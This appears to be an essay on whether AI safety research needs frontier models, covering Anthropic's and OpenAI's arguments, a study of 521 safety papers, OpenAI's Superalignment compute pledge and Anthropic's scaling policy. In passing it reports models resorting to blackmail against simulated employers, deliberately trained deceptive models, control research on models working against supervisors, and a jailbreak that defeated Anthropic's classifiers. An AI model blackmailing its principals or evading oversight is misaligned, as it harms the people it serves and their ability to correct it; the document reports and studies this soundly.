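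Christiano's experience with debate, which needed far larger models than he had expected, supports the premise about methods. The premise about change is also plausible, and it matters because the risk of failure compounds. If a safety method has a 25% chance of failing with each new generation of models, the chance that it still works after three generations without a test is 0.75³, or about 42%.

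The claim about dangers is weaker, because it is a guess about systems that did not exist in 2023. Anthropic's own plans also count partly against it. To prepare for deceptive models, the company proposed to study deception by deliberately training it into small models too weak to do harm, and it did not intend to do this with models capable of serious harm. So small models can reveal something about dangerous traits, although a trait that researchers train in deliberately may differ from one that develops by itself.

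Anthropic acknowledged that safety researchers who build frontier models may hasten the arrival of dangerous technology, while those who are too cautious may end up studying systems far behind the ones that matter. In 2023 the company said that it generally didn't publish its capability research, for fear of speeding up the field. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* (2024) describes an earlier decision by Dario Amodei, the chief executive, to hold back Claude, the company's first chatbot, in the summer of 2022, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected he had made the right decision, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

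Andy Matuschak, in a note on the essay titled *Anthropic*, found it unpersuasive because it says so little about incentives. Founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up, and he thought a company claiming it would resist them owed readers a long explanation. He also asked why other companies would pay attention to the safety work Anthropic published. Both complaints concern the company and its surroundings, so Anthropic could still do more harm than good even if all the premises about research were true.

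### Altman's claim that safety and capability go together

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a related claim the same year in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He called it "a false dichotomy" to talk about safety and capability separately. He wrote that the two are correlated in many ways and that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. He gave the shift from GPT-3 to InstructGPT and ChatGPT as an early example of models becoming better aligned.

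Altman added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase, a condition people often leave out when they quote him. He did not suggest how to measure either one, and a rising ratio may be less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose capability advances by 10 points and safety by 2 in one year, then by 20 and 5 the next. The ratio has risen from 0.20 to 0.25, but capability's yearly lead has grown from 8 points to 15. If researchers must solve some safety problem before models reach a certain level, they are now further behind.

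OpenAI has since given product releases a larger role in the argument. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety as a science in which the company learns by releasing systems step by step, rather than from theory alone. This goes beyond Anthropic's premises, which give a reason to build a large model but not to sell it. For part of 2022, Anthropic had built a large model and was not selling it.

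### A test on 521 pieces of safety research

If frontier models are necessary for safety research, most published results should depend on them. In 2026 a researcher checked this using 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, drawn from three annual surveys of the field. The researcher used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to rate how much each one's central result depended on the most capable models of its time. The model scored 477 of them on a scale from 1 to 4 and found too little evidence to score the other 44.

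A contribution scores 1 if its result needed no AI model. One example is a 2022 paper that defines reward hacking mathematically and proves results about it. A contribution scores 2 if small, old or specialised models were enough. For example, in 2024 one group developed a defence against failures that a model's developers had not foreseen, and demonstrated it on an image classifier, a text-analysis model and a small chatbot, none of them near the frontier.

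Work scores 3 if stronger models improved it but the main finding also held for weaker ones. An example is a 2025 experiment that put models in charge of tasks at simulated companies to see whether they would turn against their employers. The researchers tested leading models such as Claude Opus 4, but DeepSeek-R1, which the study placed below the frontier, also resorted to blackmail in 79% of trials of the main scenario. Work scores 4 if nobody could have established the result without frontier capability or access. An example is OpenAI's 2024 work on deliberative alignment, in which a model reasons about written safety rules before it answers. The researchers used o1, then an unreleased frontier model, and did not show the effect in any weaker model.

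Only 13 of the 477 contributions (2.7%) scored 4. Another 157 scored 3, 248 scored 2 and 59 scored 1. Many of the others used a frontier model but could have reached their central result without one.

| Group | Contributions scored | No frontier model needed (1 or 2) | Stronger models helped (3) | Frontier model necessary (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 477 | 64.4% | 32.9% | 2.7% |
| Most cited quarter | 96 | 44.8% | 47.9% | 7.3% |
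| With an author at a frontier company | 148 | 47.3% | 46.6% | 6.1% |
| With authors only at other known organisations | 280 | 70.7% | 28.2% | 1.1% |

The subfields differ more than these groups do. All 43 contributions on theory and agent foundations scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the 104 on interpretability. Of the contributions on evaluations and benchmarks, 62.5% scored 3. Control and monitoring had the highest share of 4s, at 8.9%. Researchers in this subfield design ways to supervise a model that may be working against them, and they can hardly test such a method on a model too weak to get around it.

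These figures count against the strongest reading of Anthropic's argument, that most useful safety research would be impossible without frontier models. They also count against the opposite view, that better models contribute almost nothing, because stronger models improved a third of the work and nearly half of the most cited work.

The reliability of these figures depends partly on the scoring. The study's author scored ten contributions by hand and agreed with the language model on five. The other five scores differed by one point, always between 2 and 3, and the model's score was higher in four of them. The true share of work that stronger models improved may therefore be somewhat below 32.9%. None of the ten was a 4, so this check provides little evidence about the most important category. In a second check, the model scored the same 100 contributions under three sets of instructions.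 The share of 4s was zero under both the original instructions and a stricter set, and 5% under instructions designed to favour the view that frontier models are necessary. The category was small in every case, but the exact figure of 2.7% is uncertain.

The results for the most cited quarter are harder to interpret, because citations are a poor measure of importance. Frontier companies contributed to 36.3% of the papers whose authors' employers are known, but to 52.0% of the most cited ones. Better models may let these companies do more important work, or other researchers may just read papers from famous companies more often. The comparison between frontier companies and everyone else also rests on nine papers against three, so changing a few scores would alter it considerably.

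The count omits some research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the latest of the three surveys, says that its compilers are not specialists in most of what they cover and spent about two hours on each entry. The surveys also cover only public work, so they leave out unpublished studies of unreleased models, which are the studies most likely to need a frontier model. The true share of frontier-dependent research is probably higher than 2.7%, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

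A more basic limitation is that the scale measures whether researchers could establish a result on a weaker model, not whether the result holds for a stronger one. The defence from 2024 scores 2 because it worked on a small chatbot, and it would still score 2 if it failed on every frontier model built since. These data therefore do little to test Anthropic's premise that safety methods change as models grow. They also can't show how better or worse models would have changed the same people's research, because they only describe what people did with the models they had.

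### The objection that safety companies speed up the race

A safety organisation may be wrong to build frontier models even if they help safety research. The blogger Scott Alexander made this point in 2022 by asking readers to imagine that oil companies and environmental activists belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties, where Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. AI safety seemed to him to work this way. Two of the largest safety teams belonged to DeepMind and OpenAI, the companies doing most to advance AI, and people worried about safety had helped to found both.

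Alexander recognised that the companies might answer that building aeroplanes and stopping them from crashing are complementary jobs, and that AI might be similar. The comparison with oil fits better for someone who thinks that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligent system, and that the best hope is to delay it until somebody does. Even so, he did not want safety advocates to turn against the companies. A shaming campaign would mostly slow the companies that cared about safety and leave the lead to those that cared less. Safety researchers would also risk losing the funding and access to new models that the companies gave them.

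A year later, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), Alexander was more critical. He compared Altman's essay to a statement in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat, but keeps selling oil in the meantime. He argued that even harmless chatbots do damage because they use up the time left for alignment research. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had recently expected superintelligence in about 2043, which gave researchers 20 years. After a run of impressive releases, they expected it in 2031, which left eight. Alexander thought the forecasters had overreacted, but any such shift leaves less time for the same research.

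He then tried to make the best case for moving fast. Research on strong models is worth more than research on weak ones, so a careful company with a two-year lead should slow down for two years just before models become dangerous, rather than now, when it would be studying how to stop chatbots from being rude. Faster progress now might also use up the easy improvements in algorithms, so that later progress would depend on buying more chips, which is slow and hard to hide. And an early, limited accident might frighten governments into acting while there was still time.

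Alexander doubted all of this. A company can't save its lead for later if rivals soon catch up, and OpenAI's rivals had matched its language models within months. The plan also requires companies that are racing today to stop at the right moment, when they will have the most to lose by stopping. Altman had argued for gradual releases so that society could adapt, but a company with that aim would wait for people to adapt to each release before making the next. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 soon after.

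Safety researchers disagree about whether frontier AI companies should exist. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind exist. Daniel Filan, one of the interviewees, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Another interviewee, Jamie Bernardi, thought OpenAI might have done good overall, because ChatGPT made policymakers pay attention to AI. The count of five in 17 is not an estimate of opinion in the field, because McLean did not choose a representative sample or raise every topic with everyone, and no one was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff have been among the companies' strongest critics.

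Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 is the closest thing to an experiment on how much one company can affect the AI race. It suggests that one company's restraint does little to prevent a race when a rival is about to release a similar product. By the same reasoning, one company's participation may not speed up a race much either. But Anthropic had about 50 people then. By March 2024 it was selling Claude 3, by some measures the most capable model available to the public at the time, and a company in that position puts pressure on its rivals to catch up.

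### Amodei's reply: a race to the top

Anthropic has long argued that it can make its rivals safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explained how this "race to the top" is meant to work. Anthropic publishes its safety methods, and others can copy them. It also adopts a responsible practice that attracts good job candidates. When a candidate accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He writes that after a few such conversations, the other companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press.

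Some evidence suggests that rivals do follow. After Anthropic promised in 2023 not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies, as TIME reported. But Dubach, in *Two Anthropics* (2026), points out that pressure from regulators could have led all three companies to adopt similar policies. Telling the two explanations apart would require a case in which a rival copied a practice that no regulator was asking for. Amodei's account of recruitment could supply such cases, but he doesn't say which practices spread this way, and the account is his own. In his December 2026 commentary on the essay, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz also suggests that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of what matters to applicants.

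Amodei concedes the central point of the racing objection, that "being ahead also accelerates the field", though he says the race to the top works better for the leading company. He thinks that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy despite many mistakes, and that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. Its decision that month to delay training its next model was a recent example. Evidence of acceleration appeared in the same weeks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report. METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI itself. They did not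 estimate how much Anthropic's speed accelerated its rivals.

Anthropic's critics and defenders can both cite many of its decisions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), describes an exchange between Amodei and the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin listed deals for $500 billion of compute, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a remark from the company that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly, but he thinks other considerations forced several of them. The remark about second place is hard to reconcile with Amodei's essay, in which he says that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead.

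A simple model shows what the two sides would have to settle. Let q be the chance that the careful company is the first to build a truly dangerous system. Let a be the risk of catastrophe if it does, and b the risk if a rival gets there first. The company's example lowers its rivals' risk by t, and the extra speed it brings to the field raises everyone's risk by s. The company's presence then reduces the total risk by:

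q × (b − a) + (1 − q) × t − s

Suppose q is 30%, b is 20%, a is 15%, t is one percentage point and s is two. The first term is 1.5 points and the second is 0.7. Together they exceed s by 0.2, so the company lowers the total risk by 0.2 points. If s is three points instead, the answer reverses and the company raises the risk by 0.8 points. Nobody has measured any of these quantities. In his essay, Amodei mainly argues that t is large. Mowshowitz believes that even Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence, so for him a is nearly as high as b and the gains are small. He also observes that a company racing towards superintelligence to lead on safety encourages its rivals to join both races. A company that stayed a little behind the leader might keep much of t while adding less to s.

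### Access to models, building them, and making better ones

This debate involves three separate claims: that safety researchers need access to frontier models, that they need to work for the company that builds them, and that they need models to keep improving. Each could be true without the next, and each would justify a different use of money and compute, but people on both sides often treat them as one.

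The need for access depends on the research question. Evaluating a particular model, for example to find out whether Claude Opus 4 will blackmail its employer, requires access to that model, but a mathematician who works on the theory of reward hacking needs no model. Among the 330 contributions in the 2026 study for which the type of access was clear, 64.2% used a mixture of closed models and open ones, whose parameters anyone can download, and 25.8% used only open models. In the most cited quarter, the shares were 72.0% and 12.9%. Researchers seem to gain from running the same experiment on many different models, which a funder can pay for without training any.

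The case for working at the company that builds the model is weaker. Only 1.8% of those 330 contributions, about six, relied entirely on a company's internal models. In 2023 Anthropic listed interpretability first among the kinds of work that required it to develop its own systems, yet interpretability is among the fields in which frontier models have mattered least. Outsiders can inspect and retrain a downloadable model as freely as its makers can. They can't do this with the newest closed models because the companies don't let them. In 2026 Anthropic began admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company and are supposed to have the same access as employees. Mowshowitz reports that AI companies have so far given them less access than that, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's better argument for keeping some safety researchers in-house is that somebody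 has to know how to build the latest safety methods into a product quickly. This gives a frontier company a reason to employ safety researchers, but it gives those researchers much less reason to start such a company.

Past improvements in models clearly helped safety research. Of the contributions from 2019 to 2022, 88.0% scored 1 or 2. In 2023, when capable chatbots were widely available, that share dropped to 61.3%, as more of the work benefited from strong models. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, told McLean that experiments had become much easier to do well "now that the models are much smarter", and that theory had been the best anyone could do before.

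After 2023 the pattern hardly changed, although models improved enormously. The share of work that scored 1 or 2 stayed between 61.3% and 64.8%, and the share that required a frontier model fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025. This fits what alignment researchers told Alexander in 2023. They already had plenty of work to do on existing models, and would have preferred to understand those before the next generation arrived. One of them thought the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

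Nora Belrose, whom McLean also interviewed, argues that a pause in AI development would make alignment research worse because researchers would have to test their ideas on weak models. But researchers could still study existing models during a pause, and would lose only the chance to study stronger ones. How much that loss matters depends on whether the worst dangers are still to come. If they are, stronger models would give researchers something important to study but would also bring those dangers closer. If an advance brings a useful research tool and a dangerous ability forward by the same six months, safety researchers are no further ahead. To justify faster progress on safety grounds, a company would have to show that the tool will arrive before the dangerous ability and that researchers will have time to use it.

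## OpenAI's Superalignment team and its promised 20% of compute

Safety researchers inside a frontier company can study its newest models, but they depend on its leaders for the compute to do it. In July 2023, OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work on a single long-term problem and publicly promised it compute in advance, a fifth of what the company had secured by then. OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024, and people who knew the team's work said it had never received close to that amount.

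### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Like Christiano, they did not expect RLHF to be enough, because people can't reliably judge the work of a system far smarter than they are. Most of the existing alignment team joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

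Sutskever and Leike planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up that research. To trust the system, they needed ways for AI models to help people evaluate other models. They wanted automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the network. They would also deliberately train misaligned models to check that their methods detected the worst ones.

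OpenAI would consider the problem solved only when the evidence convinced researchers in machine learning and safety. This is close to the separation view, in which other safety researchers judge the work. But OpenAI also called the task "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and invited experts who had never worked on alignment to apply. The team had its own goal and, supposedly, its own budget, but it had the same skills as the engineers around it.

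OpenAI pledged 20% of "the compute we've secured to date", spread over four years, not 20% of whatever it might buy later. The difference is large for a company that is growing quickly. Suppose a company sets aside 20 of the 100 units of compute it has secured. It keeps buying more, and uses 50 units in the first year, 100 in the second, 200 in the third and 400 in the fourth. The 20 units are then 2.7% of the 750 it uses over the four years.

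The yearly share also depends on when the company hands the compute over. One person familiar with the team told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until a large final payment. With the invented figures above, these readings give very different results:

| What the safety team receives | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all compute used |
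|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 10.7% |
| 5 units every year | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 2.7% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 4.25% | 2.7% |

OpenAI's pledge covers four years, ending in July 2027. If the company could leave nearly all of the compute to the final year, it could give its safety team almost nothing for the first three without breaking the pledge. On that reading, nobody could have shown in 2024 that OpenAI had broken it.

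The announcement also left unclear who would receive the compute. OpenAI first dedicated it to the new team's effort, but later dedicated it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". OpenAI called the team its main bet on basic research and said it expected many other teams to contribute.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

The team published its best-known result, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), in December 2023. Its researchers wanted to know whether people could train a model smarter than themselves. No such model existed, so the researchers used a weak model in place of the human supervisor.

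They began by training a small model on a task with correct answers. The small model then labelled new examples, and made mistakes. Next, the researchers trained a much larger model on those faulty labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on the correct answers, which showed how well it could do with a perfect supervisor. They summarised each experiment in one number:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (best possible score − weak supervisor's score)

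If the weak supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, and the large model gets 90% when trained on correct labels but 75% when trained on the supervisor's faulty ones, then the large model has recovered 15 of the 30 points, or half the gap. If it had copied all the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, it would have recovered nothing.

In nearly every experiment, the student outperformed its supervisor. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model has already learned much about most tasks from its original training, so the supervisor's labels only have to show it which task to do. They also found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, even though the training rewarded copying.

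The size of the gain varied with the task. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model of roughly GPT-2's ability supervised it. Recovery rose to nearly 80% when the training objective also rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted its supervisor's labels. On chess puzzles, models trained by the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing. Training in stages, with each model supervising a slightly larger one, improved the results.

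Students did worst at predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, the task closest to OpenAI's products, and usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Reward models make these predictions in RLHF, so Burns and colleagues concluded that the method would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

They noted two ways the analogy might fail. GPT-4 was trained on a vast amount of text by people who could do these tasks well, whereas no text shows superhuman performance, so a future model's superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out. A future model will also have learned a lot about how people think, which may make it better at imitating human mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, supports some of this caution. It traces the main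 limits to the quality of the weak supervisor and to the training objective, and advises against training the student on weak labels for too long. Burns and colleagues had seen the same problem when the supervisor was much weaker than the student, whose accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the first pass through the data was complete.

The project drew heavily on OpenAI's engineering. The researchers used a series of models whose original training compute varied by a factor of ten million, and private data from ChatGPT's reward models. They thought success would also help engineers, because it would make current models easier to align. On this evidence, safety research and engineering worked well together inside OpenAI. However, the method works with any pair of weak and strong models, and the team had planned much larger projects.

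### Refused requests and resignations

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them. A few days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited about six people familiar with the team, all of whom said it had never received anything close to the promised compute.

Kahn's sources said that OpenAI had never set the 20% aside. The team got its compute from the company's ordinary budget, which managers revised every quarter, and received far less than the pledge implied. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. One source said the shortage had stopped the team from pursuing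 its more ambitious ideas.

Most of the sources thought the problem worsened after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then reinstated him after the staff rebelled. Sutskever, who had voted to fire him, never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over its compute. One source disagreed, saying the shortage had existed from the start.

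These people spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. But Leike gave a similar account under his own name. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. BTW Media quotes him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until they reached a "breaking point". Palazzolo writes in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* that Leike also thought the team had too little say over the company's work.

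Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and agreed that the company had to keep improving its safety work. They described an approach based on rigorous testing, a "very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put more effort into testing models under development and less into working out how to make future, more powerful ones safe. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company was folding the team into its broader research efforts. If Kahn was right, OpenAI was also changing what its safety researchers studied.

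That summer, five senators wrote to OpenAI about its safety policies, asking first whether it would honour its 20% commitment (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). OpenAI answered that it would continue to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). Altman then wrote, in a post reproduced by NDTV, that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company".

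Altman presented this as a restatement of the July 2023 pledge, but it covers much more work. In 2023 OpenAI promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, which it described as additional to its existing work on making products such as ChatGPT safer. If all safety efforts count towards the 20%, OpenAI could reach the figure by testing chatbots for offensive answers and filtering dangerous requests, without using any of the compute for superintelligence alignment. The original announcement did refer to many teams, which supports OpenAI on the narrower point that the compute was never meant for one team alone.

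### Later reorganisations at OpenAI

More safety researchers left during 2024. In August, Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had gone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had resigned because he had lost trust in its leaders, estimated that about 16 of some 30 people remained.

In 2024, OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness group, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, so it dealt more with policy than with training models. That September, OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in early 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist".

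According to Data Phoenix, Mission Alignment helped communicate OpenAI's mission to employees and the public, and was also supposed to check that the company's internal operations were consistent with that mission. Despite its name, the team did not research how to align models. OpenAI described it as a support function and its closure as a routine reorganisation. The closure is weak evidence about alignment research, although it removed a group whose job included holding the company to its stated purpose.

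In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and added OpenAI's denial. The company said that the team still existed and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, but they disagreed about whether this meant Preparedness had been disbanded. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety systems, was among several people who had recently left the company's safety and alignment teams.

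### Separate teams and embedded researchers

Many of OpenAI's critics conclude that a separate safety team is subordinate in practice if it does not control its own resources. Superalignment had its own name, leaders and research agenda, as the separation view recommends. But it had to ask managers who were also responsible for building the next model for the compute to run large experiments. If Kahn's sources are right, the team's independence depended on Sutskever's personal standing and did not last once he lost it.

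Several safety experts told Aaron Holmes of The Information that separating Superalignment from the rest of OpenAI's research may have been a problem all along, partly because separation can set the two groups against each other. The Next Web adds that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on, since its members are not the people closest to the models. For example, researchers who worked alongside the launch team before the GPT-4o update of April 2025 might have turned their work on users' emotional reliance into a launch test sooner.

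That argument is strongest for faults in products that a company is about to release, because the launch team wants to know about them and can use the findings within days. Superalignment, however, worked on models that did not exist yet. If a researcher joins a product team to study a question about superhuman systems, no colleague needs the answer this year, and a manager with a deadline will have more urgent work for them. Ngo described the same pressure in computer security.

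Embedding can also make it harder to say who is responsible. As The Next Web points out, regulators, reporters and OpenAI's own staff could hold a named team to account for judging that a model was too dangerous. This is harder when the judgement belongs to several people inside the teams shipping the product. OpenAI says these people all report to a head of safety, which could restore some accountability if the head of safety sets their priorities and pay and can overrule the product's managers.

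The two positions are compatible, because one is about who controls the budget and the other is about where people work. OpenAI could have given too little compute to a team that it should never have separated. It could also have given the researchers compute that no product manager could take back, whether it kept them together or spread them across the company. The public evidence from 2023 and 2024 supports the claim about control fairly well, but it shows much less about whether the same researchers achieved more after OpenAI moved them.

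### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful missing evidence is a comparison with other teams. Chips were scarce, and engineers working on capabilities presumably had requests refused too. If managers turned down, say, eight of every ten requests from Superalignment and seven of every ten from everyone else, the team suffered from a general shortage, and its only special grievance was the broken promise. If they turned down only two of every ten from everyone else, they were putting safety last. Kahn's sources described only the refusals of their own team's requests. OpenAI could make the comparison from its records of requests and chip use, but it has not published them.

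It would also help to know what the 25 people did next. If most were still working on supervising superhuman models a year later, with at least as much compute, OpenAI had mainly reorganised the programme. It had ended the programme if most were testing the next product. Outsiders can learn part of this from research papers and departure announcements, but these reveal least about people who stayed and published nothing. A former member who publishes less may have been doing more useful work inside the company.

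People who favour embedding safety researchers among engineers would expect their findings to change more decisions. Testing this would require a list of the serious concerns that safety staff raised before and after embedding, and what the company did about each. The public knows of only a few such cases, usually because something went wrong or because OpenAI chose to announce them. In April 2025, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts. In August 2026, soon after it divided up the work of Preparedness, it slowed the development of its next model over cybersecurity risks. Both cases fit either view, although the first seems to count against embedding and the second in favour. A company may overrule its safety staff wherever they sit, and it may slow down for a danger that is too obvious to ignore.

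## Anthropic's promise to make development wait for safeguards

In September 2023, two months after OpenAI's 20% pledge, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy. If its models became dangerous faster than it could build safeguards, the company would stop training or releasing them until the safeguards were ready. OpenAI's pledge had given safety researchers a claim on compute, but no power to delay the engineers training the next model. Few companies have come closer than Anthropic to the veto view. The company kept to the policy's main rule through two difficult launches in 2025, then replaced it with a much narrower one in February 2026.

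### How the 2023 policy worked

The policy covered only catastrophes, which Anthropic (2023) defined as disasters on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A program that only plays chess was ASL-1. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to add much to what a search engine offers. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could gather resources and survive without human help.

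Each level had two kinds of safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model any further, Anthropic had to protect its weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them and governments could do so only at great expense. Before anyone used the model, even inside the company, leading experts had to try and fail to get seriously harmful help from it, spending dozens of hours on each dangerous subject.

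Anthropic planned to test for the next level every three months and every time a model's "effective compute" quadrupled. Effective compute includes gains from better training methods, so a model trained twice as efficiently counts as having used twice the compute. The tests were meant to give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Suppose the danger begins at 60 units, so the tests trigger at 10. In the worst case, researchers test a model just below 10 units, find nothing, and test it again just below 40. The model has then passed the warning point but not the danger point, so training can continue for a while as the researchers finish their work.

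If a test raised an alarm and the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they were not ready, it would pause training and check whether the alarm was false. If it was, the company would write better tests, amend the policy and resume. Otherwise, training would stay paused until the safeguards were ready. If the model had already passed the danger point, Anthropic would lock down the weights and its executives would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

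The promise reverses the usual order of work, in which engineers build a model and safety staff do what they can before the launch date. If engineers could train an ASL-3 model in six months but the security team needed ten months to protect it, hiring more training engineers would save no time, while hiring more security engineers might save four months. Even a chief executive who cared only about revenue would therefore have a reason to move people and money into safety. Anthropic later called this an "internal forcing function". But the promise also gives executives a reason to hope that the tests find nothing, and Anthropic's own staff ran the tests and interpreted the results.

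In a footnote, Anthropic refused to treat a risk as acceptable just because other companies' models posed it too. It allowed itself to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent global catastrophe, but only after consulting governments. Any other change to the rules needed approval from the board of directors, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable.

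Anthropic rewrote parts of the policy in October 2024. Researchers had previously waited for a fixed test to trigger. Now the people who wanted to proceed had the burden of proof, and had to make a positive case that a model was still far enough from a dangerous threshold. Anthropic loosened other rules. It dropped the sixfold margin, because nobody could yet estimate such a margin with confidence, and allowed six months between rounds of tests. Anthropic also reported that in the policy's first year it had finished one round three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk.

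### Two launches in 2025

In mid-February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team messaged Dario Amodei on Slack. They feared that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was days from release, could help people create biological weapons if it lacked the right safeguards, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025). Competitors were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed, according to Infobae's Spanish retelling of Bloomberg's report. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

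Amodei described the decision as painful, but the delay was only about a week, and the tests came out the way the company would have wanted. The episode is better evidence about whose concerns a company heeds than about how long a delay it would accept. Two months later, OpenAI overruled expert testers who could say only that the new GPT-4o felt slightly off. Anthropic's safety staff could name a danger that the policy already covered, and they had a defined level to test against, so their chief executive would have found it awkward to dismiss their concerns.

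Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that in trials graded by biosecurity experts, the model helped novices plan biological weapons significantly better than Google search or earlier models did.

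The most important of these were classifiers, separate AI systems that scan users' messages and the model's answers for dangerous material. Anthropic trained them to detect the long chains of specific questions that a bioweapon builder might ask. It also paid people to report jailbreaks that could defeat all the safeguards at once. By the launch, one researcher had found such a jailbreak and received $25,000, and Anthropic had fixed the fault. Kaplan said the company was trying to block only the worst weapons, such as those that could start a pandemic. That kept the alignment tax low, since a broader filter would have refused more legitimate questions and driven biologists to a rival's chatbot.

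Anthropic did not need to pause, because the safeguards were ready when the model was. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with making it develop the classifiers. This is plausible, because Kaplan had told TIME earlier that month that the company was preparing in advance to avoid affecting customers. With over $2 billion in annualised revenue at stake, the company had a strong incentive to finish the safeguards if the launch depended on them.

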